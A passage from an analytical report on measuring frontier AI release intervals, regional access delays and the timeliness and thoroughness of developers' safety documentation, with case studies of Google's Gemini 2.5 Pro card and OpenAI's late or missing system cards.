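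The mean has a less obvious weakness. Consecutive intervals add up to the time between the first release and the last, so their mean depends only on those two dates and the number of releases:

mean interval = (date of last release − date of first release) ÷ number of intervals

For Anthropic, the mean interval is 244 days divided by 10. It would be the same whether the company had released a model every 24 days or nearly all of them in one week. The median does depend on the spacing, but with only three or four intervals, one more release can also change it a lot.

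A small number of intervals can also suggest a false trend. By 9 June, Anthropic's flagship intervals for the year were 70, 42 and 12 days, which looked like a sharp acceleration, but the next was 84 days. Three different values in random order will run from longest to shortest one time in six, so such a sequence is weak evidence that releases are speeding up. Google has only one flagship interval, which is too few to show a trend.

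The time since the latest release needs separate treatment because that interval hasn't ended. On 5 November, Anthropic's latest flagship was 65 days old. Entering 65 days as a finished interval would understate its eventual length. Leaving it out can bias the median downwards, because a long interval is more likely than a short one to be unfinished on any given day.

An unfinished interval is still useful because it sets a minimum length. Anthropic had four finished flagship intervals (12, 42, 70 and 84 days) and a fifth that would be at least 65 days, so the median of all five had to be between 65 and 70, well above the 56 calculated from the finished ones alone. Fable 5.2 was released on 9 November, which made both the fifth interval and the median 69 days. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive, and the statistical methods they use,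 called survival analysis, would work for a longer log of releases.

### Comparison with 2024 and 2025

Epoch's table of record-setting reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) gives earlier release dates for OpenAI. The company released o1-mini on 12 September 2024, o1 on 17 December and o3 on 16 April 2025, at intervals of 96 and 120 days. All three of its completed intervals between flagship releases in 2026 were shorter. The comparison probably exaggerates the change, because Epoch's table omits models that set no record, and OpenAI released other models in those months.

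Google's releases show the opposite pattern. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, 232 days after Epoch's date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It then took 93 days to release Gemini 3.1 Pro and 236 to release Argon. By Anthropic's notes, 73 days passed between Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and Opus 4.6, which is similar to Anthropic's longer gaps in 2026.

Larger counts combine several companies. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counted flagship releases by seven developers and found average gaps of 29 days in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. These are gaps between releases by any of the seven, so multiplying by seven gives a rough average for each company of 203 days in 2024, 98 in 2025 and 56 in 2026. The last figure matches the 2026 medians for OpenAI and Anthropic, though partly by luck. The earlier figures are probably too high, because the calculation treats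 all seven as equally active from the start, and Segreto notes that much of the field arrived after March 2023.

Epoch also tracks which model leads its capability index. The Decoder reports that the lead changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, and that the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year. These figures reflect competition between companies, and the lead can change often even if each company releases models at a steady pace.

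The counts indicate that flagship models probably come out more often now than in 2024, both across the industry and at OpenAI. They are not enough to calculate a precise rate of acceleration for any one company, and they provide little evidence that Google's top models are coming out faster.

### GovAI's study of delays in Europe

The region field gets little attention in most logs, but it is central to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which compares access to language models in the EU and the UK with access in the United States. The paper covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or failure to release.

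Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The share delayed or withheld generally fell over time, and the researchers found no such cases in either market among models released publicly in the first five months of 2026. In that period, companies released several models, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

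Claude 3 Opus best shows why the study records more than one release date per model. People in the EU waited 71 days longer than Americans to use it on Anthropic's website, when it was the highest-ranked model on Epoch's index, but European software developers got API access on the same day as American ones. A log with one date for each model would have shown either a 71-day delay or none, and both would have been wrong for some users.

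GovAI also recorded the cause of each delay separately from its length. Of 68 delays and non-releases, it attributed 56 mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law, and nine to other reasons such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support. The total appears to count the EU and the UK separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68. The number of different models affected is therefore probably lower.

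The release dates are more certain than the reasons for delays. GovAI calls its attributions tentative and says that regulation was not necessarily the only cause in the 56 cases. Press coverage was less cautious. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, introduced the whole 11% as the result of data protection rules. Public explanations often come from the companies, which may prefer to blame a regulator rather than admit that a product was not ready. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

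## Measuring how late a safety document is

Documentation lag is the number of days between a model's release and the publication of its system card or an equivalent safety report:

documentation lag = date of the safety document − date of release

If a developer releases a model on 2 March and publishes the model's card on 12 March, the lag is 10 days. The lag is zero if the card comes out on release day and negative if it comes out earlier. Before calculating the lag, a tracker has to decide which day counts as the release and which document counts as the safety report. Depending on those choices, one OpenAI card from 2025 was either 23 days late or on time.

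### Starting and stopping the clock

First outside access is usually the better starting point. People outside the company are using the model from that day, and the developer cannot delay the start date by calling the model a preview. The American state laws use almost the same test. General availability is also a defensible starting point, because a trial with a few partners exposes few people to the model. The developer may also still be changing the model during the trial, so a card written then might describe a version that ordinary customers never receive.

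Lag can be measured to the first safety document of any kind, or to the first one that reports dangerous capability evaluations. Using the first document rewards a developer for publishing quickly even if the document is nearly empty, while waiting for the evaluations gives no credit for a useful early document, so a log should record both dates. Unless otherwise stated, the lags below run from first outside access to the first safety document of any kind.

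A developer can be on time whether lateness is counted from early access or from general availability if it publishes a document at each stage. At the request of the US government, OpenAI gave a small group of trusted partners early access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, and it published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) the same day. It published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, when the models became generally available.

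### Dating a document

The date printed on a card doesn't always give an exact lag, because some developers print only the month. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives its publication date as February 2026. Google released the model on 19 February, so from the card alone, the lag could be anywhere from zero to nine days.

A document's text can also change while its printed date stays the same. OpenAI still gives 3 September as the publication date of the GPT-6 Astra card, although it rewrote parts of the alignment section on 9 September. The additions include a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI lists the edit in its change log, without which a reader might assume that the warning had been there on release day.

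The printed date is occasionally wrong. In 2024 OpenAI added a short section on risk to its web page about GPT-4o and labelled it "Updated May 8, 2024", five days before the model came out. Archived copies show that the section first appeared between 24 and 26 July.

File dates provide a rough check on when a company published a document. A PDF usually stores its creation time, and a web server may report when a file last changed. But a company can finish a PDF days before posting it, and uploading a corrected version can replace the original date.

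Archived copies are stronger evidence, because an outside party made them at a known time. A document must have appeared between the last copy without it and the first copy with it. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by a campaign group that wants AI development paused, links to archived copies of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card from 17 April and 2 May 2025. Only the later copy mentions external testers. The copies therefore show that Google added that information between 23 and 38 days after releasing the model. PauseAI and TIME both date the change to 28 April, 34 days after the release.

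Time zones can change a measured lag by a day. The archive made the first of those copies at 04:41 on 17 April in Universal Time, when it was still the evening of 16 April in California. A log should use one time zone, preferably the developer's.

To catch later edits, a tracker has to save the card on release day and compare it with new copies. Software can detect changes, but a person still has to judge whether they matter. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) for OpenAI's GPT-5 card gives each saved version a hash, a string of characters calculated from the contents, which changes if even one letter does. The hashes for 2 and 5 September 2026 differ, but only links changed between those captures, and the language on risk stayed the same.

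Edits can substantially change a safety document after it is published, as they did with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro card. In the 16 April version, Google said it had carried out evaluations and adversarial testing "prior to release". The 9 May version describes the same work but omits that phrase, along with a promise to publish reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences". Some scores for the March model also changed. For example, its improvement over an older Gemini model in following instructions safely went from 12.6% to 4.3%. Google said it had recalculated the results with improved tests and that readers should not compare them directly with earlier cards.

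The missing words may be a matter of style, since Google had told reporters that it tested the model before release. But anyone trying to establish when the tests took place would want the April wording, and Google's link to the card now leads to the later version. Press reports also disagree on the original's length, with Fortune counting six pages and TIME eight. A saved copy has seven numbered pages.

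### The Gemini 2.5 Pro case

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with the label "experimental" and without a safety document. Within days it extended access to all free users of its Gemini app, writing on X that it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap".

On 2 April, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that documentation was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was experimental. She said Google meant such releases to be limited, so that it could collect feedback and improve the model before a full launch, when it would publish a card. She also said that Google had already run safety tests.

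The explanation applies much better to a small trial than to a free product with hundreds of millions of potential users. It also depends entirely on a label that Google chose. If time under the "experimental" label didn't count as delay, a developer could keep a model undocumented for as long as it liked without being late.

Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after release, when it began calling the model a preview. The card listed evaluations under Google's Frontier Safety Framework among the tests Google had run, but gave no results for them. Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon". Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) gives his two possible explanations, that Google had not finished its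 testing or that it had adopted a policy of withholding results until a model reached all its users. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report once the whole model family was generally available.

Google added the results on dangerous capabilities in the 28 April update. By the 9 May version, it had also explained why it had expected the model to be safe. Google sets alert thresholds well below the capability levels it considers dangerous. If a model stays under an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next round of tests will stay under the dangerous level. Its tests of Gemini 2.0 had therefore made it confident about Gemini 2.5.

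That reasoning would let Google release a model before completing a full round of tests on it. But when Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model reached the alert threshold for one level of cyberattack capability. Google concluded that the model had not reached the dangerous level, but planned to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. The card doesn't include test dates, so readers can't tell from it whether the tests were unfinished in March, as Bankston suspected. Either way, the delay kept useful information about the model's cyberattack capability from the public.

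On 29 August PauseAI's British branch published an open letter signed by 60 members of the UK Parliament, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. The signatories accused Google of a "failure to honour" its international commitments, and objected to the sparse first card and the wait for it. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that they asked Google to define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the outside bodies that test each model, with the dates of their tests.

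Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said it had given the institute access only after the release on 25 March. The institute's tests therefore could not have informed Google's decision to release the model.

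The case has several lags, each accurate for a different question.

| Event that stops the clock | Date in 2025 | Days after 25 March |
|---|---|---|
| First model card | 16 April | 22 |
| First results on dangerous capabilities | 28 April | 34 |
| Google names outside testers | 29 August | 157 |

Changing the start date matters just as much. Epoch AI's table dates the model to 31 March, which would cut the first lag to 16 days. If the lag is measured from general availability, which Google had not yet announced in April, the first card was early.

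### Two readings of the pledge

PauseAI argues that Google broke the spirit of its Seoul commitment to assess risks before deployment, taking outside evaluations into account where appropriate. It infers that Google did not do this properly because the card was late and did not mention external testing. PauseAI also argues that Google broke the letter of its commitment to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risk. Google did not answer when Fortune asked about the British institute in April.

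Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, objected to the first charge. He pointed out that Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities, but had not promised to do so by the day of public deployment. The White House commitments didn't set that deadline either. He thought Google might have broken its promise to assess risks before deployment, depending on the facts and on how one read "assess". He also thought Meta and xAI were far worse than Google at publishing evaluation results.

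Others replied that a promise to inform the public implies doing so in time to be useful, which most people would take to mean when the model comes out. They argued that a company that wanted two months could have written that into the pledge. PauseAI's supporters added that they cared about the card being a month late mainly because it suggested that Google had not tested the model thoroughly before release. After reading PauseAI's fuller account, Stein-Perlman agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied, though he did not consider these particular commitments very important.

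He was right on the narrow question of dates, because the pledge sets no deadline that a 22-day lag could breach, even if it was reasonable to expect a card sooner. The promise to explain outsiders' involvement also has no deadline, but Google received a direct question in April and didn't answer it for months. The argument that lateness shows poor testing is weaker than either complaint, since a late card can still report thorough tests.

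### OpenAI's late and missing cards

OpenAI had taken much longer the year before, when it released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and published the system card on 8 August, 87 days later. At launch, OpenAI said that the card was forthcoming and that the model did not score above "medium" in any risk category it tracked. It did not give a score for each category, although its own framework called for a public scorecard with those scores. The risk section that appeared on the GPT-4o page in late July gave only an overall rating of medium. The August card included the rating for each category and the evaluation results behind it.

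For deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, the measured delay depends on the starting date. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced on 2 February that ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, could use it that day. *We're in Deep Research*, a commentary written soon after the launch, complained that OpenAI had published no system card, no discussion of adversarial testing and no explanation for their absence. OpenAI had published a system card for a smaller model, o3-mini, two days before the launch.

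OpenAI published its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) on 25 February, the same day it began extending the tool to subscribers on the $20 plan (Willison, 2025). The lag is 23 days from the Pro launch, when users first got access, and zero from the wider release. (TIME gives the first lag as 22 days, which is one day short.) According to the card, OpenAI completed rigorous safety testing before the Pro launch, then probed selected risks further before broadening access.

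This is a better defence than Google's "experimental" label, because OpenAI did restrict access at first and described what it had done with the extra time. But Pro subscribers had used the tool for three weeks without a system card. If the main tests were complete by 2 February, OpenAI could have published those results and added the rest later, which is close to what it did with GPT-5.6.

OpenAI never published a card for GPT-4.1, which it released on 14 April 2025. It argued that the model was not at the frontier because the company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. It published a safety report for those two when it released them on 16 April, so it was able to document a launch promptly that week. Kahn and Nolan counter that OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose evaluation had found some risks, though below the level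 at which OpenAI would withhold a model. Without a new report, outsiders could not tell whether the improvement had brought GPT-4.1 any closer to that level.

### Deep Think and Gemini 3.1 Pro

In the cases so far, everyone agreed on which model needed a document. It was less clear whether Google's update to Gemini 3 Deep Think on 12 February 2026 needed one, because Google presented it as a better reasoning mode for an existing model.

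Google opened the update to subscribers on its most expensive consumer plan and to selected researchers and businesses through the API. It published scores and a methods document, Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), which explains how it tested Deep Think on olympiad problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, programming contests and other benchmarks. The document does not cover safety. A tracker who measured the lag from release to the first technical document would have recorded zero.

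Google had documented Deep Think in two different ways. It published a separate card for an earlier version, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), but its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) described Deep Think as an optional setting of Gemini 3 Pro. Google relied on this second view when it first told Gallagher that the existing evaluations applied, and later mentioned additional tests. According to thezvi's blog post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google did not think the gain in capability triggered its framework's requirements, but planned to share the extra results shortly.

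Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, offered a partial defence. He argued that how well a model reasons depends on how much computing power it uses for each answer, and that anyone willing to spend enough could already get better results than Deep Think's from existing models. On that view, the flaw lay in safety frameworks that test a model at only one level of computing power. Developers should instead estimate what a model could do with, say, $1,000 of computing power per task, so that a new mode would bring few surprises.

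thezvi's answer was that this moves the obligation without removing it. If users could already build something equivalent, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro that way at its launch. If they could not, the new mode needed its own tests. Making an expensive technique available at the press of a button also puts it within reach of people who could not have built it themselves.

In any case, the premise turned out to be wrong. On 19 February Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and thezvi reports that the updated Deep Think was a configuration of that model. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) describes the Deep Think upgrade as the new model's technical foundation. Both accounts support Gallagher's inference that subscribers had used an unannounced model for a week.

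The lag is therefore best recorded as seven days, from the release of the update to the publication of the underlying model's card. According to thezvi's summary, Google's safety documents for 3.1 Pro conclude that Deep Think looked no more dangerous than the ordinary version after accounting for its extra cost. That is reassuring, but a week earlier Google had referred Gallagher to evaluations of an older model.

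### Release-day documents in 2026

The table covers the main models of 2026 for which a log records at least the release month. "Unconfirmed" means only that the log has no dated document to compare with the release. The developer may well have published one on time.

| Model | First outside access in 2026 | Safety document | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March | Card, 5 March | 0 |
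| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, selected partners | Preview card, 26 June; full card, 9 July | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, selected organisations | Card, 3 September | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | Addendum to the Astra card, 26 October | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November | Card, 17 November | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Card, 9 June | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Card, 1 September | 0 |
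| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update | 12 February | Card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | Card, February | 0, by Gallagher's account |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | Card, day unknown | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon | October and November | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
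| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | August | Card, day unknown | Unconfirmed |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | September | Card, day unknown | Unconfirmed |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July | Card, day unknown | Unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | August | Card, day unknown | Unconfirmed |

OpenAI has the clearest record. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) are each dated the day the model was released. OpenAI also documents smaller models and updates. It published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day it released GPT-6.1 Terra, and its index page, *Deployment safety*, lists further documents for October updates to GPT-6 Sol and Luna. A tracker should measure each addendum's delay from the release of the update it covers, because counting from the original model's release would make an addendum published on time look weeks late.

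Coverage can still be incomplete when the recorded delay is zero. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, which the company sold as a separate model. Anyone matching documents to the name "GPT-5.4" would have missed this gap.

California's SB 53 does not fully explain the improvement since 2024, because OpenAI had begun to publish on time before the governor signed the bill. TIME's account of the deep research delay contrasts it with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with a same-day report. The law's release-day deadline probably helps keep cards on time.

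Google's recent record is harder to establish. It has published cards for several Flash models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, but the cards give only a month, so they can't confirm that Google published them on release day. Google has published fuller reports on severe risks less often. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's page for full evaluation results and mitigation plans still listed only the report for Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November. Unless Google published one elsewhere, Gemini 3.1 Pro still had no full report five months after release, although its card had come out promptly.

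For the remaining companies, the main evidence is Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that presents developers' disclosures as trading cards. In late November it covered 28 models, including Grok 4.6, Muse Spark 1.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It gives only a month for each, so it shows that these developers had documented the models by November but not whether they did so on release day. A model card may also omit dangerous capability evaluations. The site covers only a selection of models, so we can't infer from the absence of the Gemini 4 models and Fable 5.2 whether they have cards.

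Outside testers publish on their own schedules, so a report published after a model's release may describe tests that finished before it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra to OpenAI on 13 November, four days before the model's release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) appeared on 2 December, 15 days after the release.

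### Counting cards that never appeared

A card that is never published has no lag to record, and a spreadsheet will usually leave the blank cell out of an average. A developer's average therefore looks better if it withholds a card than if it publishes the card late. The following seven cases show the size of the effect.

| Model | Lag in days |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 |
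| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
| Deep research | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 87 |
| GPT-4.1 | Never published |

The set is an illustration, not an industry rate, because it combines three punctual releases with some of the best-known late ones, from only two companies. Adding every punctual release of 2026 would lower the median to zero.

GPT-4.1 can be included in the median by ranking its lag last. The seven lags in order are 0, 0, 0, 22, 23, 87 and "never", so the median is the fourth, 22 days. Leaving out GPT-4.1 halves the median to 11 days, midway between the third and fourth of the remaining six values, 0 and 22.

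The mean can include GPT-4.1's missing card only if the tracker makes up a delay for it, such as the number of days since release. On 5 December 2026 that was 600 days, which would raise the mean from 22 days to about 105. The mean would then keep growing by one day a week even if no developer released or published anything. The median would stay at 22 days. It becomes unusable only when at least half of the cards are missing, and at that point the share missing is more useful.

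The choice of clock has as large an effect as the missing card.

| Rule | Median in days |
|---|---|
| First access to first card, GPT-4.1 included | 22 |
| First access to first card, GPT-4.1 left out | 11 |
| First access to first dangerous capability results, GPT-4.1 included | 23 |
| Wider or general release to first card, GPT-4.1 included | 0 |

The last figure is zero because Google published its card before general availability and OpenAI published the deep research card on the day of the wider release. GPT-4o's delay remains 87 days because ordinary users had access from the start.

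A tracker could legitimately leave GPT-4.1 out if OpenAI was right that the model needed no card. But the tracker has to settle that with a rule about which models need documents, written before anyone looks at the dates. The rule should also cover whether the Deep Think update counts as a release that needed its own document. Counting it adds a lag of seven days to the set and lowers the median from 22 days to 14.5.

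## Judging how thorough the reported evaluations are

A model card published on time can still contain little information, so a tracker also has to determine from the card what the developer tested, how hard the developer tried to bring out the model's abilities, and whether the results support the developer's conclusions. Several groups have written checklists for this, but many comparisons start with page count, which is a cruder measure.

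### Page counts

Comparisons of safety documentation made in July 2026 listed 319 pages for Claude Fable, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3. The 319-page figure is consistent with Anthropic's joint card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI published two cards for GPT-5.6, and Google split its information on the Gemini 3 models across several documents. Readers can't tell whether 26 pages is everything Google disclosed unless the comparison names the documents behind each figure.

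It is more informative to count the pages on each subject, as the Future of Life Institute did for its 2025 summer index.

| Document | Total pages | Pages on dangerous capabilities | Pages on outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 122 | 36 | 2 |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 16 | 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 14.5 | 1 | None listed |

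Anthropic's card was almost four times as long as OpenAI's, but it had only a little over twice as many pages on dangerous capabilities and fewer pages on outside testing. DeepSeek's report was longer than Google's but contained no safety evaluations. These page totals leave out companion documents, such as Anthropic's 25-page report on its safeguards and a 45-page Google paper on whether models can evade oversight. They also depend on the version counted, since Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was less than half as long as the later one.

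Page count is a poor indicator of depth above about a dozen pages, but a very low count is still informative. Meta's single page on severe risks mentioned expert-designed tests for weapons and cyberattacks but gave no results, and one page had little room for them.

### What the AI Safety Index records

For each edition of the index, the Future of Life Institute prepares evidence sheets for its expert panel to grade. One sheet, "Dangerous Capability Evaluations", summarises what companies have disclosed about testing their flagship models in five areas of risk. The institute collected evidence for the summer 2026 edition up to 3 June.

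| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattack | Automating AI research | Misalignment | Manipulation | Final version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but Google described the later changes |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
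| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes, under misalignment | Not stated |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | No details | One benchmark score | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not stated |

Relying on one column can be misleading, as Z.ai's row shows. The company tested the version it released but gave no details of those tests. The last column also covers only the final round of tests under a company's safety framework. OpenAI ran its misalignment tests for GPT-5.5 on earlier checkpoints, so a "yes" in that column does not mean that every result in the card describes the released model.

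The number of evaluations is also easy to misread. The Future of Life Institute listed ten biological and chemical evaluations for Claude Opus 4 in summer 2025, six for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in winter 2025, and five for Opus 4.7 in 2026. Anthropic may not have tested less thoroughly, because developers have good reason to drop a test once models score too high for it to be informative. One of the five evaluations for Opus 4.7 is a large exercise in which nine biologists and two chemists probed the model for dangerous help.

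The lack of human uplift trials matters because they are the most direct test of whether a model helps. These trials compare people working with and without the model. The institute found none for any of the nine flagship models in 2026. Anthropic had run two for Opus 4.6, the model before Opus 4.7. Google had preliminary results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, but that trial used older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

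The sheets also record baselines, which are scores from people or other models that readers can compare with a model's result. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols. Twelve people with doctorates took the same test, and OpenAI reported that an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. xAI compared Grok 4.1 with other models and, on some tests, with people, but assigned it no risk level, so readers cannot tell what score the company would have considered concerning.

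Some decisions depend very little on test scores. To decide whether Opus 4.7 could automate AI research, Anthropic checked whether the pace of its models' progress had doubled for a sustained period. It also relied on the judgement of the executive in charge of its safety policy, who considered whether the model could replace senior researchers. Anthropic ran task-based tests too, but did not use them for this decision. A tracker who only counted evaluations would give credit for tests that did not affect the decision.

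### How hard the testers tried

A second sheet covers elicitation. The most common methods are giving the model more time to reason, giving it tools, using a version trained not to refuse, and allowing several attempts. The Future of Life Institute found at least three of these in the disclosures on Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark. For Grok 4.1 it found only the use of versions without safeguards, and for the other four companies it found nothing.

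The number of attempts can change a score enormously. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts, and a 96% chance in 30. OpenAI allowed GPT-5.5 12 attempts at each hacking challenge. Meta reported results for Muse Spark on Cybench, another set of hacking challenges, with one to 30 attempts. One company's single-attempt score can't be meaningfully compared with another's 12-attempt score.

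Elicitation can also vary within a card. Anthropic used extended reasoning in most of its biological tests of Opus 4.7, but turned it off for the cyber tests and left other settings at their defaults. The model did have a tool for working through problems between steps in the cyber tests. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro mentions only its Deep Think mode, so the institute took the rest of Google's elicitation methods from the earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro, which the card refers readers to. That was reasonable, but a stricter reader could insist that Google describe what it did for the newer model.

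Some companies disclosed more over the three editions. In summer 2025 xAI had no relevant card for Grok 3, but by that winter it had published results for Grok 4. Meta published one page without results for Llama 4 and later published detailed results for Muse Spark. None of the editions lists any safety evaluations from DeepSeek. The institute cannot verify what companies report, so these changes are firm evidence that reporting improved but weaker evidence that testing did.

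### The STREAM criteria

The index's sheets are broad and leave much to the grader's judgment. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a much more detailed standard for one kind of test, benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that measure chemical and biological ability. They chose 28 criteria, in six groups, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

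| Group | Examples of what a report should contain |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat the test relates to, the results that would indicate or rule out danger, a sample question |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, how the developer graded answers, how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact version tested, the safeguards active at the time, the techniques used |
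| Performance | Typical scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty |
| Baseline | Who the human experts were, how they scored, how their test differed from the model's |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have overturned it, how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment |

A report partly satisfies a criterion if it contains certain minimum details, and fully satisfies it if it also contains all or most of the details on a longer list. The scores measure only the quality of reporting, so a company could score well by perfectly describing a weak test.

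In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available, so the results probably make the industry look more thorough than it is. Of the 23 criteria, at least one report fully met eight, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the other seven. No company gave a sample question or a full account of its elicitation, and none stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

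Reporting also varied between tests within the same document. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one of its o3 benchmarks and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

Missing details can change what a result appears to show. On six tests, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison was uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

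OpenAI's report used the same virology test but asked models to pick a single correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. The test's developer, SecureBio, later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably stopped distinguishing between strong models.

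### What audit cards add

STREAM has little to say about who did the testing and on what terms. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed that every evaluation report should cover six things:

- the evaluators' expertise and background
- what they evaluated and for what purpose
- their methods
- their access to the model, computing power, time and money
- how the company chose and paid them, and any conflicts of interest
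- whether anyone independent reviewed the work

Testers' access to the model matters because someone limited to the public version, with its safeguards on, may learn little about what the underlying model can do. Scope also matters, since a company can truthfully advertise outside testing that covered only hacking. Evaluators who depend on the developer for income or future access also have a reason to be lenient.

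Staufer and colleagues scored each feature of 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 as zero (no information), one (minimal information) or two (a comprehensive account). Scope averaged 1.25 and methods 1.15, but access averaged 0.35 and conflicts of interest and selection only 0.15. No report included an explanation of when its findings would no longer apply, for instance after further training. This omission is serious when developers update models every few weeks and rely on earlier results.

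A report could earn full marks by stating that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why, so the scores measure how open reports are about independent review rather than whether it took place.

Companies have since disclosed more, partly because the Future of Life Institute asked them. OpenAI told the institute that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. OpenAI must approve the publication of pre-release findings and has the final say on what appears in its system cards. Google DeepMind also pays its testers and writes its own summaries of their findings. A reader who sees only a company's summary cannot rule out that a tester softened a conclusion, though these terms do not show that any did. The institute found no company that had commissioned outside experts to check its internal evaluations of its flagship model.

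### Whether the results support the claims

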